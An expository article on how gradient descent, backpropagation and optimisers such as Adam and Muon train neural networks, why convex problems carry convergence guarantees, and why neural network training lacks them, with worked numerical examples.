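# Gradient descent and convex optimisation in machine learning, and whether their simplicity explains how modern AI behaves

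## How gradient-based training works

Gradient descent is a method for finding a point where a function takes a low value. It computes the slope at the current point, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. Developers train nearly every modern AI system, including the large language models behind chatbots, with some version of it. In training, the function measures how badly the model does its task, and the point is the full set of adjustable numbers inside the model. Convex optimisation is the branch of mathematics that deals with functions shaped like a single bowl, for which theorems guarantee that methods like gradient descent reach the bottom. The functions used to train neural networks do not have that shape.

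Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by four components, all of them explicit. The architecture is a formula that turns an input into an output and contains adjustable numbers, the parameters or weights. In a neural network this formula alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero; each such pair is a layer. The data are examples of the task. The loss, L, is a single number that measures how badly the model does on them. The last component is the update rule:

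w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, which usually start at random values. The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets how far the weights move, and the minus sign makes them move in the direction that decreases the loss.

### One weight, then two

Take a model with one weight, which predicts wx from an input x. The data consist of a single example, x = 2 with target 6, so the right weight is 3. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(wx − 6)², which for this example is ½(2w − 6)². Its slope is 4w − 12. With η = 0.1 and a start at w = 0, the run begins like this:

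| Step | Weight | Prediction | Loss | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | −12 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.48 | −7.2 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 3.84 | 2.33 | −4.32 |
| 3 | 2.352 | 4.704 | 0.84 | −2.592 |

Putting the slope into the rule gives w ← 0.6w + 1.2, so the distance to 3 shrinks by a factor of 0.6 at every step. The steps get shorter even though η stays the same, because the curve flattens towards the bottom. If the learning rate is too large, each step takes the weight further from 3. At η = 0.6, for example, it jumps from 0 to 7.2, then to −2.88, then to 11.2.

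The mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published gradient descent in 1847. According to *Cauchy and the Gradient Method* (Lemaréchal, 2012), he wanted to calculate the six numbers that fix the orbit of a heavenly body, but the usual way of solving the equations, by eliminating unknowns one after another, often failed. Cauchy proposed instead to reduce the sum of the squares of the equations' errors. He said little about whether this always leads to a solution, and the further paper he promised on the subject "does not seem to exist", Lemaréchal writes.

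With one weight, the slope is a line of school calculus. A network chains many weights one behind another, and the slopes take more work. Suppose that the model first multiplies the input by a weight a, giving an intermediate value h = ax, and then multiplies h by a weight b, giving the prediction p = bh = abx. Start at a = b = 1 with the same example. Then h = 2, p = 2 and the loss is 8. The chain rule of calculus states that the slope through a chain of operations is the product of the slopes of the separate operations, so one can work back from the loss:

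- slope with respect to the prediction p: p − 6 = −4
- slope with respect to the weight b: −4 × h = −8
- slope with respect to the intermediate value h: −4 × b = −4
- slope with respect to the weight a: −4 × x = −8

With η = 0.05, both weights move from 1 to 1.4. The prediction rises from 2 to 3.92, and the loss falls from 8 to 2.16.

This backward calculation is called backpropagation. *Why Backprop Goes Backward* (Gundersen, 2018) explains why it runs in that direction. At any point in the network, most of the calculation is local and easy. The exception is the slope of the loss with respect to that point's output, which depends on everything further along. If the calculation starts at the loss, this slope has already been worked out by the time it is needed. In the example, the −4 at the prediction was used for both b and everything before it.

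The same reuse also limits the amount of computation. Each multiplication in the forward pass (the run from input to loss) needs about two in the backward pass, one for the slope of the weight and one for the slope of the value that the weight multiplied. Computing the full gradient therefore takes about as much computation as two more forward passes, however many weights there are, plus the memory to keep intermediate values such as h. Another way to estimate the gradient is to nudge each weight in turn and rerun the network to see how the loss changes. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that would take 1.6 trillion forward passes for a single step.

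The slope for a was −4 × b × x, which contains the current value of b. In a deep network, the slope for each weight likewise depends on many other weights. As Rhee explains in *The Learning Mechanics Introduction to Neural Networks*, changing one weight in layer 3 also changes the gradients in layer 17. This dependence causes much of the difficulty in later analysis.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams brought the procedure to wide attention in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). They put less emphasis on the arithmetic than on the result that units in the middle of the network, which are neither input nor output, "come to represent important features of the task domain", although the rule includes nothing about features.

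### Batches, momentum, Adam and Muon

The loss of a language model is an average over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far too many to process for one step. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates the gradient from a random batch of the data. If the one-weight model is given a second example, x = 1 with target 2, the first example fits exactly at w = 3 and the second at w = 2, and the average loss is lowest at w = 2.8. The two slopes there are −0.8 and +0.8, so the full gradient is zero and full gradient descent would stop, but a batch of one example still pushes the weight up or down. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, writes the batch gradient in general as the true gradient plus noise that averages to zero.

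The theory for handling such noise is older than neural network training. In *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, Robbins and Monro (1951) wanted to find the setting at which an experiment gives a required average response when every trial is noisy. Apte notes that stochastic gradient descent is their method with a zero gradient as the required response. The steps have to shrink fast enough for the noise to die away, but slowly enough for the weights to travel any distance. Step sizes of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on meet both conditions. Large training runs also lower the learning rate, but on different schedules. DeepSeek's largest batches held 94.4 million tokens out of 33 trillion, about three millionths of the data, so the run took at least 350,000 updates.

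Momentum replaces the latest gradient g with a running sum in which older gradients count for less, m ← βm + g. At β = 0.95, DeepSeek's setting, the sum builds up to 20 times the slope in a direction where the slope stays the same from batch to batch, but shrinks to about half the slope where its sign flips every time. The step therefore mostly follows directions in which the slope is consistent across batches. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) describes the gradient plus an average over time as a skeleton that almost every later optimiser (update rule) has inherited.

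Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, gives every weight its own step size. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm̂/(√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all gradients are multiplied by 100, the factor cancels. In the one-weight example, Adam's first step at the default η = 0.001 moves the weight from 0 to 0.001, whether the slope is −12 or −1,200. When a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, m is small relative to √v and the steps shrink.

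Practitioners mostly use a variant, AdamW, which also pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. This "weight decay" stabilises training, but it also steers the weights away from the exact lowest point of the loss. Apte proves that plain gradient descent with constant decay settles away from the minimum. In the one-weight example with decay 0.1, DeepSeek's value, it would end at 2.93 instead of 3.

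Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, works on whole matrices of weights, whereas Adam works on each weight separately. A matrix of momentum values is a sum of patterns of different strengths, called singular values. Muon keeps the patterns and sets all their strengths to about 1. For example, the matrix with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05) contains a pattern of strength 10, which acts on the sum of the two inputs, and one of strength 0.1, which acts on their difference. Adam's first step would scale all four entries to the same size and so lose the weak pattern. Muon turns the matrix into one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), in which both patterns are equally strong. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the purpose is to learn in rare directions as well as in the few dominant ones.

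DeepSeek approximates this result with ten rounds of matrix multiplication per step. The evidence suggests that this extra work is often worthwhile. Earlier work cited in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that Muon matched AdamW with about half the training computation. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters, and its lead grew with the batch size. Muon also needs only one running average per weight, while Adam needs two (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). In *Muon optimizer*, Jordan recommends Muon only for the matrices inside a network and AdamW for the input and output layers, and DeepSeek did much the same.

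Despite their differences, these methods all start from the gradient that backpropagation computes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) treats Muon as a "preconditioned gradient descent", meaning gradient descent that corrects the gradient before each step. The same description fits Adam.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model is trained in several stages, which differ far more in their data and objective than in their update rule. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a huge body of text, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. Fine-tuning on worked examples usually keeps this loss but replaces the text with a much smaller set of good answers.

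In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem four times and is correct once. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method DeepSeek used, compares each score with the group's average, so the correct answer gets a positive weight and the three wrong ones get negative weights. In outline, the loss is calculated by multiplying the logarithm of each answer's probability by its weight, adding the results, and reversing the sign. Backpropagation and the optimiser then work as they did in pretraining. But the training data now depend on the model, because it generates different answers after each update and the next gradient is computed from those.

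DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields this way. It then trained one final model to match the specialists' probabilities on text that the final model had produced. This step also used gradients to minimise a loss.

Optimisers that share a kind of update can still give different results. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compares models of 1.2 billion parameters, pretrained with AdamW or Muon and then fine-tuned with either. All four combinations worked, but on a test of school mathematics, the models with the longer pretraining scored between 26.4% (AdamW, then Muon) and 33.8% (Muon throughout). The evidence is less settled for reinforcement learning. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites reports of both small gains and instability with Muon, and its own measurements show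 that the choice of optimiser changes the size of the steps and how they spread over directions.

### Bowls and saddles

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line segment joining any two of its points. The one-weight loss is convex because its graph is a parabola that opens upward. A local minimum is a point with no lower point nearby. In a convex function, every local minimum is also a global minimum, meaning that no point anywhere is lower.

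The two-weight loss is ½(2ab − 6)², or 2(ab − 3)², and it is not convex. The pairs a = 1, b = 3 and a = 3, b = 1 both have loss 0, but halfway between them, at a = b = 2, the loss is 2, so the graph rises above the line joining the two points. Chaining two weights made the loss non-convex, even though the model still only multiplies x by a number, as the one-weight model did.

It also created a saddle. At a = b = 0 the loss is 18 and both slopes are zero. The loss falls to 8 along the diagonal to a = b = 1, but rises to 32 along the other diagonal to a = 1, b = −1. The surface is shaped like a mountain pass, which is a low point along the ridge and a high point on the route between valleys. If started exactly at the saddle, the full-gradient rule would never change a or b. Any point where the gradient is zero, whether a minimum, maximum or saddle, is called a stationary point.

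Telling these apart requires the curvature, which is the rate at which the slopes change. The Hessian is a table that lists this rate for every pair of weights. For the one-weight loss, it is the single number 4. At the saddle, its rows are (0, −12) and (−12, 0), which gives a curvature of −12 along the diagonal that leads down and +12 along the one that leads up. Positive curvature in every direction means the point is at the bottom of a bowl. The largest curvature in any direction (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) is called the sharpness. A Hessian for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have more than 10²⁴ entries, so for large models researchers instead estimate a few summary numbers, such as the sharpness.

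### Three questions

Anyone who trains a network can record every weight, gradient and loss value at every step. Simon and colleagues therefore argue that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden. But "understanding" can mean several things, and the small models above are enough to show how those meanings differ.

Training starts from a = b = 1, with η = 0.05. Both weights move to 1.4, then 1.69, then 1.74. This slightly overshoots the square root of 3, about 1.73, and the weights then settle towards that value.

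Every pair of a and b whose product is 3 has zero loss, so the pair that gradient descent reaches also depends on where it starts. Starting from a = 1 and b = 2, for example, it ends near a = 1.37 and b = 2.18. On more rugged functions, small differences in the starting point or step size can lead to very different minima, according to the lecture slides of the LMU Munich course Optimization in Machine Learning.

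Solutions that fit the training data equally well can behave differently on other inputs. In the two-weight model they all behave the same, because every solution multiplies its input by 3. But consider a model with two inputs that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on one example in which both inputs are 1 and the target is 2. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) both fit this example perfectly, but given the new input (1, 0), the first pair predicts 1 and the second predicts 2. Gradient descent from zero reaches (1, 1), because the two slopes are equal at every step. Rhee shows more generally that, for linear models of this kind, gradient descent that starts at zero and takes very small steps arrives at the solution with the smallest weights. The behaviour of such a model on new inputs can therefore be worked out from the rule with pen and paper. For a language model, a complete log of the training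 run would record the path the weights took, but it would not show how the model responds to a request unlike anything in its training data.

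## Theorems on why convex problems can be solved reliably

In symbols, the last section's definition of a convex function f is that, for any points u and v and any fraction s between 0 and 1,

f((1 − s)u + sv) ≤ (1 − s)f(u) + sf(v)

The left side is the height of the graph at a point between u and v, and the right side is the height, at that same point, of the straight line joining the graph's points at u and v. Most of this section's guarantees for gradient descent follow from this inequality.

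### From one slope to the whole function

Suppose u is a local minimum and v is any other point. If s > 0 is small enough, the point (1 − s)u + sv lies so close to u that f is no lower there than at u. The convexity inequality then gives f(u) ≤ (1 − s)f(u) + sf(v). Subtracting (1 − s)f(u) from both sides and dividing by s leaves f(u) ≤ f(v). Since v could be any point, u is a global minimum.

Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, gives this proof as one instance of a "local to global phenomenon". Another instance concerns slopes. The inequality can be rearranged as

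[f(u + s(v − u)) − f(u)] / s ≤ f(v) − f(u)

As s shrinks to zero, the left side becomes the slope at u in the direction of v, so that

f(v) ≥ f(u) + ∇f(u)·(v − u)

(The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding the results.) The right side is the tangent at u, which lies on or below the graph everywhere. In the one-weight model of the last section, the loss at w = 0 is 18 and the slope is −12, so the loss at any w is at least 18 − 12w. The loss and slope at w = 0 are therefore enough to show that no negative w has a lower loss. If the slope at u is zero in every direction, the tangent is flat, so no point has a lower loss than u. This is not true of the two-weight loss, whose slopes are both zero at the saddle although other points have a lower loss.

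The tangent gives enough information to build an algorithm. The algorithm starts with a region that contains the minimum, measures the gradient at the region's centre of gravity, and discards the side on which the tangent rises. Bubeck proves that each cut removes at least 37% of the volume, whatever the gradient is. But the number of cuts needed grows with the number of variables, and computing a centre of gravity in many dimensions is very hard. Gradient descent uses the same information with far less computation, if the learning rate is right.

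### The limit on the learning rate

For the quadratic ½λx², the curvature is λ and the slope is λx, so a gradient step replaces x by (1 − ηλ)x. The error shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means λ < 2/η. If the curvature is higher, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. The one-weight loss has curvature 4, so its learning rate must stay below 0.5. At η = 0.6 the factor is −1.4, so that run moved further from 3 at every step.

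A quadratic in many weights splits into independent problems of this kind, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian. Distill's *Why Momentum Really Works* writes the remaining loss as a sum of these parts, and the part that shrinks most slowly determines the overall rate of convergence. Because these problems are independent, gradient descent diverges along any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η, even if every other direction is nearly flat. Cohen (2026) explains in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* that the traditional theory extends this limit to other functions by assuming that the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout the run.

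The graph of f = ½(x² + 100y²), where x and y are the two numbers to adjust, is a long narrow valley with curvature 1 along x and 100 along y. The limit therefore keeps η below 0.02, which makes progress along x slow.

| Rule | x-error at each step | y-error at each step | Steps for a thousandfold reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| η = 0.021 | × 0.979 | × −1.1 | never, since y diverges |
| η = 0.01 | × 0.99 | × 0 | about 690 |
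| η = 2/101 | × 0.980 | × −0.980 | about 345 |
| Momentum, η = 4/121 | × 0.818 in the long run | × −0.818 in the long run | about 35 |

At η = 0.021, slightly over the limit, the y-error grows by 10% a step. The best constant rate is 2/101, which multiplies the size of both errors by 99/101 each step. In general, if μ is the smallest curvature and M the largest, the best constant rate is 2/(μ + M) and the factor is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ = M/μ is the condition number, here 100.

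Momentum replaces κ in that factor with its square root, so in the long run the error shrinks by a factor of 9/11 a step, or a thousandfold in about 35 steps. The best settings are β = (9/11)², about 0.67, and η = 4/121, about 0.033. Without momentum, gradient descent would diverge at that learning rate. Starting from rest at x = y = 1, the first thousandfold reduction takes 56 steps because the y-error more than doubles at the first step.

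These settings are safe on quadratics, but Wright (2025) reports in *Optimization in Theory and Practice* that they can fail to converge on other strongly convex functions (those whose curvature is at least some positive μ everywhere) once κ exceeds 18. More cautious settings converge, but the best rate proved for them is no better than plain gradient descent's.

The 2/η limit also assumes that η stays constant. In the valley, a step with η = 1 removes the x-error and multiplies the y-error by −99. A second step with η = 0.01 removes the y-error, so the run reaches the exact minimum in two steps, even though the first exceeds the limit by a factor of fifty. Choosing these steps requires knowing both curvatures. For strongly convex functions in general, Wright describes a recent schedule with occasional very long steps, for which the number of steps needed scales as about κ^0.79, compared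 with κ for a constant rate.

### A guarantee that ignores the number of weights

Some convex functions have no largest curvature. The graph of |w| has slope −1 or +1 right up to the kink at the bottom, so the steps never get shorter. With η = 0.1, a run that reaches 0.05 alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. Such functions still have a guarantee, and its proof takes only a few lines.

Assume that f is convex, that its gradient never has length greater than G, and that the run starts at distance D from a minimum w\*. Write gₜ for the gradient at step t and dₜ for the distance from the current weights wₜ to w\*. Since the next weights are wₜ − ηgₜ, expanding the square gives

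dₜ₊₁² = dₜ² − 2η gₜ·(wₜ − w\*) + η²|gₜ|²

By the tangent inequality, gₜ·(wₜ − w\*) is at least f(wₜ) − f(w\*), the amount by which the current loss exceeds the minimum. Call this excess eₜ. Then

2ηeₜ ≤ dₜ² − dₜ₊₁² + η²G²

In other words, a step taken where the loss is high must bring the weights closer to the minimum, up to an error of η²G². And the weights can only come closer by so much in total. If one adds up this inequality over T steps, all the distances cancel except the first, which is D, and the last, which one can drop because its square is never negative. Dividing by 2ηT leaves

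average excess ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

A larger learning rate covers the distance in fewer steps but raises the second term. The bound is smallest when η = D/(G√T), where it equals DG/√T. Because the loss is convex, the loss at the average of all the weights visited is no higher than the average of their losses, so the same bound holds for the averaged weights. For |w| with η = 0.1, the second term is 0.05, which is the loss at which the run got stuck. The average of the weights 0.05 and −0.05 is 0, the minimum.

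The bound shrinks slowly as T grows. With D = 10 and G = 1, the excess is at most 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after a million. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, which Bubeck calls "in some sense" astonishing, although D and G may themselves grow with that number. The best η depends on T, but if T is not known in advance, using η = D/(G√t) at step t worsens the bound by only a logarithmic factor.

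In *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, Bu, Xu and Mao (2026) give the same derivation for random batches. It bounds the expected loss if the batch gradient equals the full gradient on average and its mean squared length is at most G². They also point out that f need not be convex everywhere, because the bound on the average loss only requires the tangent inequality to hold between each point visited and the minimum. A related bound covers the last weights instead of the average. In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) compared this bound with real language-model runs, and a later section discusses that comparison.

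### Faster rates and their limits

If the curvature is at most M everywhere, the function is called "smooth", and the gradient shrinks as the run approaches the minimum, so the steps get shorter even when η is fixed. With η = 1/M, every step lowers f by at least |∇f|²/(2M). Wright uses this to show that the excess is at most MD²/(2T) after T steps. If the function is also strongly convex, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − 1/κ.

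| What is known about f | Gradient descent | Best order possible | Steps for ten times the accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slopes at most G | DG/√T | DG/√T | 100 times as many |
| Curvature at most M | MD²/(2T) | MD²/T² | 10 times as many, or about 3 times at best |
| Curvature between μ and M | shrinks like (1 − 1/κ)ᵀ | shrinks like (1 − 1/√κ)ᵀ | about 2.3κ more, or of the order of √κ more at best |

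The entries for the best possible order come from lower bounds that Nemirovski and Yudin published in 1983. They counted how many times a method must obtain the value and gradient of an unknown function before it can find a good point. To prove a lower bound, one constructs a function on which every method of a certain kind is slow.

Bubeck's example for smooth functions, which follows Nesterov, is a chain of variables in which each is tied only to its neighbours and only the first is pulled away from zero. If a method starts at zero, the first gradient involves only the first variable, the second gradient at most the first two, and so on. In a chain of five, the minimum lies at 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, but after two steps the last three variables must still be zero. In general, the excess after T steps is at least 3MD²/(32(T + 1)²). The argument applies to methods that move only along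 combinations of gradients already seen, and it requires at least 2T + 1 variables. The bound is for the worst function in the class, so the same methods may do much better on an easier one.

For smooth functions this left a gap, since gradient descent guarantees 1/T and the lower bound allows 1/T². Nesterov closed it in 1983 with a method that needs one gradient per step:

wₖ₊₁ = yₖ − (1/M)∇f(yₖ)

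yₖ₊₁ = wₖ₊₁ + (k/(k + 3))(wₖ₊₁ − wₖ)

Ordinary momentum measures the gradient at the current weights. Nesterov's method first moves ahead in the direction of the last step and measures the gradient there. It carries over a share of the last step that grows from 0 through ¼ and ⅖ towards 1. Bubeck says the intuition behind the method is "not quite transparent". Its excess is at most 2MD²/T², and a version for strongly convex functions replaces κ with √κ in the guarantee. In logistic regression, κ can be as large as the number of training examples, so with a million examples the guaranteed number of steps could fall by a factor of about a thousand.

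If the lowest part of the loss function is flat, the loss could approach its minimum while the weights kept drifting along the flat part. Mathematicians had ruled this out for plain gradient descent, but the question remained open for Nesterov's method until October 2025. Jang and Ryu then proved, in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, that the weights converge to a single minimum. They found the proof with the language model GPT-5 Pro.

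The proof begins with a continuous version of the method, in which a point moves with friction. For each minimum, there is an energy that never increases along the point's path. Suppose the path kept returning close to two different minima. Subtracting one energy from the other cancels most of the terms, and the remaining terms imply that the two minima are the same. About 80% of the model's arguments were wrong, and the two mathematicians picked out and combined the useful ones. They later withdrew a further claim, about motion with less friction, because it relied on a model-generated argument that they had not checked carefully enough. Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen built on the first announcement and also proved convergence for the step-by-step method.

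### Certificates

All these bounds contain quantities such as D, which depends on the unknown minimum, so someone who already has a set of weights needs a different test. *The smoothed duality gap as a stopping criterion* compares the true excess, which nobody can compute, with three computable substitutes.

For a strongly convex function, the gradient at a single point w is enough to bound the excess, which is how far f(w) is above the minimum. If the curvature is at least μ everywhere, the graph lies on or above a bowl of curvature μ that touches it at w. The bottom of this bowl is |∇f(w)|²/(2μ) below f(w), so the excess is at most that. In the valley above, μ is 1. At x = 0.1, y = 0, the bound is 0.005, which equals the excess. At x = 0, y = 0.1, the bound is 50 but the excess is only 0.5, so the bound holds but is loose.

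Duality provides certificates for problems with constraints. Suppose that a buyer needs at least 4 units of protein and 5 units of iron. A kilogram of beans costs €2 and contains one unit of each. A kilogram of lentils costs €3 and contains one unit of protein and two of iron. Three kilograms of beans and one of lentils meet both requirements for €9. Could another mix be cheaper? With b kilograms of beans and l of lentils, the requirements are

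b + l ≥ 4

b + 2l ≥ 5

Adding them gives 2b + 3l ≥ 9. The left side is the price, so no mix that meets the requirements costs less than €9. Anyone can check this without knowing how the buyer found the plan.

The proof used a multiplier of 1 for each requirement. Other multipliers also give valid bounds, as long as they are not negative and no food counts for more than its price in the combined requirement. With 2 for protein and 0 for iron, the bound is €8, which still shows that the €9 plan is at most €1 too expensive. Finding the highest bound is itself an optimisation problem, called the dual. For linear programs, where the objective and constraints are all linear, as they are here, Wright shows that the highest bound equals the lowest cost whenever a solution exists.

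The general construction is similar. We write the constraints as gⱼ(w) ≤ 0, choose multipliers uⱼ ≥ 0, and minimise f(w) + u₁g₁(w) + u₂g₂(w) + … while ignoring the constraints. The added terms are zero or negative at any permitted w, so this minimum is never above the constrained minimum of f, whether or not the functions are convex. If some choice of multipliers makes the two minimums equal, the problem has strong duality. *Convex Optimization Models* (2019) states that strong duality typically requires convexity.

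A gap can remain when the buyer must choose whole packets. If a packet costs €2 and contains 2 units of iron, 5 units require three packets, which cost €6, but the highest bound that any multiplier gives is €5. The whole numbers are not a convex set, because the midpoint between two neighbouring whole numbers is not a whole number. Allowing fractions of a packet to obtain a bound is an example of convex relaxation, which comes up again in the section on what can be predicted and checked.

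### Convex methods in machine learning

Many classical learning methods minimise a sum of losses over the training examples, plus λ times a penalty on the weights. The prediction is a linear score, w·x. If the two classes carry the labels y = +1 and y = −1, the quantity z = y(w·x) is positive when the score has the right sign. The main methods differ in the loss:

- linear regression: the squared difference between score and target
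- logistic regression: ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ)
- support vector machines: max(0, 1 − z), which is zero once the score is right by a margin of 1

Each loss is a convex function of the score, and the score is linear in the weights. A convex function of a linear expression is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions, which makes the total loss convex in the weights. The usual penalties, the sum of the squared weights (ridge regression) and the sum of their absolute values (the LASSO), are convex too.

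Kernel methods extend this to curved relationships. They describe each input by a fixed list of features, such as its similarity to every training example. The features may be complicated functions of the input, but the prediction is still linear in the weights, unlike in the two-weight model of the last section.

*Lagrange Duality* notes that the dual is sometimes the easier problem to solve. The dual of a support vector machine has one multiplier per training example, and the multiplier is zero for every example that the model classifies correctly and that lies outside the margin. The remaining examples are the support vectors. The dual uses the inputs only through a similarity between pairs of examples, so users can substitute another suitable measure of similarity, called a kernel, without computing the features themselves.

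When a convex problem is solved, the final loss does not depend on the starting point, the random seed or the software. Users of neural networks generally do not have this guarantee. If two teams get different values for the same convex problem, at least one of them has made an error or stopped too early.

A convex loss may not have a single best set of weights. In the last section's example with two inputs, the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² is convex, but every pair of weights that adds up to 2 minimises it. Where gradient descent ends then depends on where it starts. The later section on which solution training finds covers the tendency towards the smallest one. There may also be no minimum. With one example, x = 1 and y = +1, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e⁻ʷ), which keeps falling as w grows.

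A ridge penalty solves both problems, because it makes the function strongly convex. Adding 0.05(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss with two inputs leaves exactly one minimum, at w₁ = w₂ ≈ 0.952, and every sufficiently careful run ends there. The penalty also makes the result easy to check, because it guarantees a curvature of at least 0.1. Given the weights (0.95, 0.95), anyone with the data and the formula for the loss can compute the two slopes, −0.005 each, and conclude from the bowl argument that the loss is at most 0.00025 above the minimum. They don't need a record of the training run.

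### What convexity leaves open

A convex problem can still be slow to solve. The guaranteed number of steps can be enormous if κ is large, and the theorems assume that the user knows constants such as M and μ. Practitioners usually don't know them, and often search for a suitable step size as they go (a "line search"). Wright observes that many methods run much faster in practice than their worst-case bounds, so a bound may be a poor estimate of how long a particular problem will take.

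A certified minimum also does not imply good predictions on new data. Linear regression with as many weights as examples can fit any set of targets exactly, provided that no example's inputs are a linear combination of the others'. If the targets are coin flips, the fitted model has zero loss and is provably optimal, but it predicts new flips no better than chance. Guarantees about new data need further assumptions, for example about how the examples were drawn and how large the weights may be.

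The theorems also do not cover the choice of loss. Suppose a model must predict a single number for the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 96. Minimising the squared error gives their mean, 20, whereas minimising the absolute error gives their median, 1. Both problems are convex, and each answer is provably optimal for its loss. Which answer is useful depends on what the prediction is for, because 20 is right for estimating a total and 1 for describing a typical case.

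## Theorems on why training a neural network has no such guarantee

The function |x|, which drops the minus sign from a number, is enough to show that the last section's theorems do not cover neural networks. Take a network with two hidden units that predicts

ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x)

where ReLU ("rectified linear unit") replaces negative numbers with zero. At w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the first unit passes on positive inputs, the second turns negative inputs positive, and the sum is exactly |x|. At w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1 the units have swapped jobs and the output is the same. Halfway between, at w₁ = w₂ = 0, the output is zero for every input. If the loss were convex, this useless network would have to fit |x| as perfectly as the two at the ends.

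Training can also go wrong here. Let the data be x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. If the weights start at 0.02 and 0.08, both units output zero at x = −1. Small changes to the weights do not alter that, so this example contributes nothing to the slopes. Training on the other example raises both weights equally until they reach 0.47 and 0.53. The network then correctly predicts 1 at x = 1 but wrongly predicts 0 at x = −1. The loss is ½, both slopes are zero and no nearby point is lower, so this is a local minimum but not a global one. If the starting weights are small and equally likely to be positive or negative, half of all runs end this way, because both weights start with the same sign. With ten hidden units, a run fails only if all ten weights start with the same sign, which happens about once in 512 runs.

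Reordering the k units of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output of any network unchanged. There are k! possible orderings, so a solution with ten different units has about 3.6 million equivalent copies. If the loss were convex, the average of all the copies of a best solution would also have the lowest loss. But in that average, all ten units have identical weights, so together they compute only what a single unit could. The loss is therefore non-convex whenever a layer of units can achieve a lower loss than one unit could.

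### How hard training can be

Non-convexity removes a guarantee, but it does not by itself make training hard. The two-weight loss of the first section is non-convex, yet any two weights whose product is 3 minimise it. Proofs of hardness come from complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

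*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an early result by Blum and Rivest about a network with two hidden units and one output unit. The hidden units are step functions, which jump from one value to another at a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights make this network fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. A ReLU can also make training hard. Linear regression is a convex problem, but applying one ReLU to its output makes finding the best fit NP-hard.

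Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, placed the general training problem in a class that is probably harder than NP. The class ∃ℝ (read "exists R") contains every problem that can be translated efficiently into the question of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, introduce it with the problem of finding the fewest guards needed to see every spot in an art gallery. The guards may have to stand at points whose coordinates cannot be written down briefly, so there may be no short solution for a computer to check. For this reason, nobody has been able to show that the problem belongs to NP. ∃ℝ is known to contain all of NP, but nobody has proved that it is larger.

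A square-packing problem also shows how hard such systems can be. A fast method for solving them would let mathematicians compute, to any accuracy, the side length of the smallest square that can hold eleven unit squares without overlap. In 2021, according to Abrahamsen and colleagues, mathematicians knew only that this length is between 3.788 and 3.878.

The proof translates a system of equations into a training set. Two types of equation are enough, x + y = z and xy = 1. In the two-weight model, a training example with input 1 and target 1 imposes the second type, because the model fits it exactly only if ab = 1. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer, three outputs, no non-linear function, and data made of zeros and ones. But it assumes that an adversary chooses which units are connected. With all connections present, the same linear networks would be easy to train.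 It also requires an exact optimum, computed with exact real numbers. Abrahamsen and colleagues list these limitations and call their result an indication of practical difficulty.

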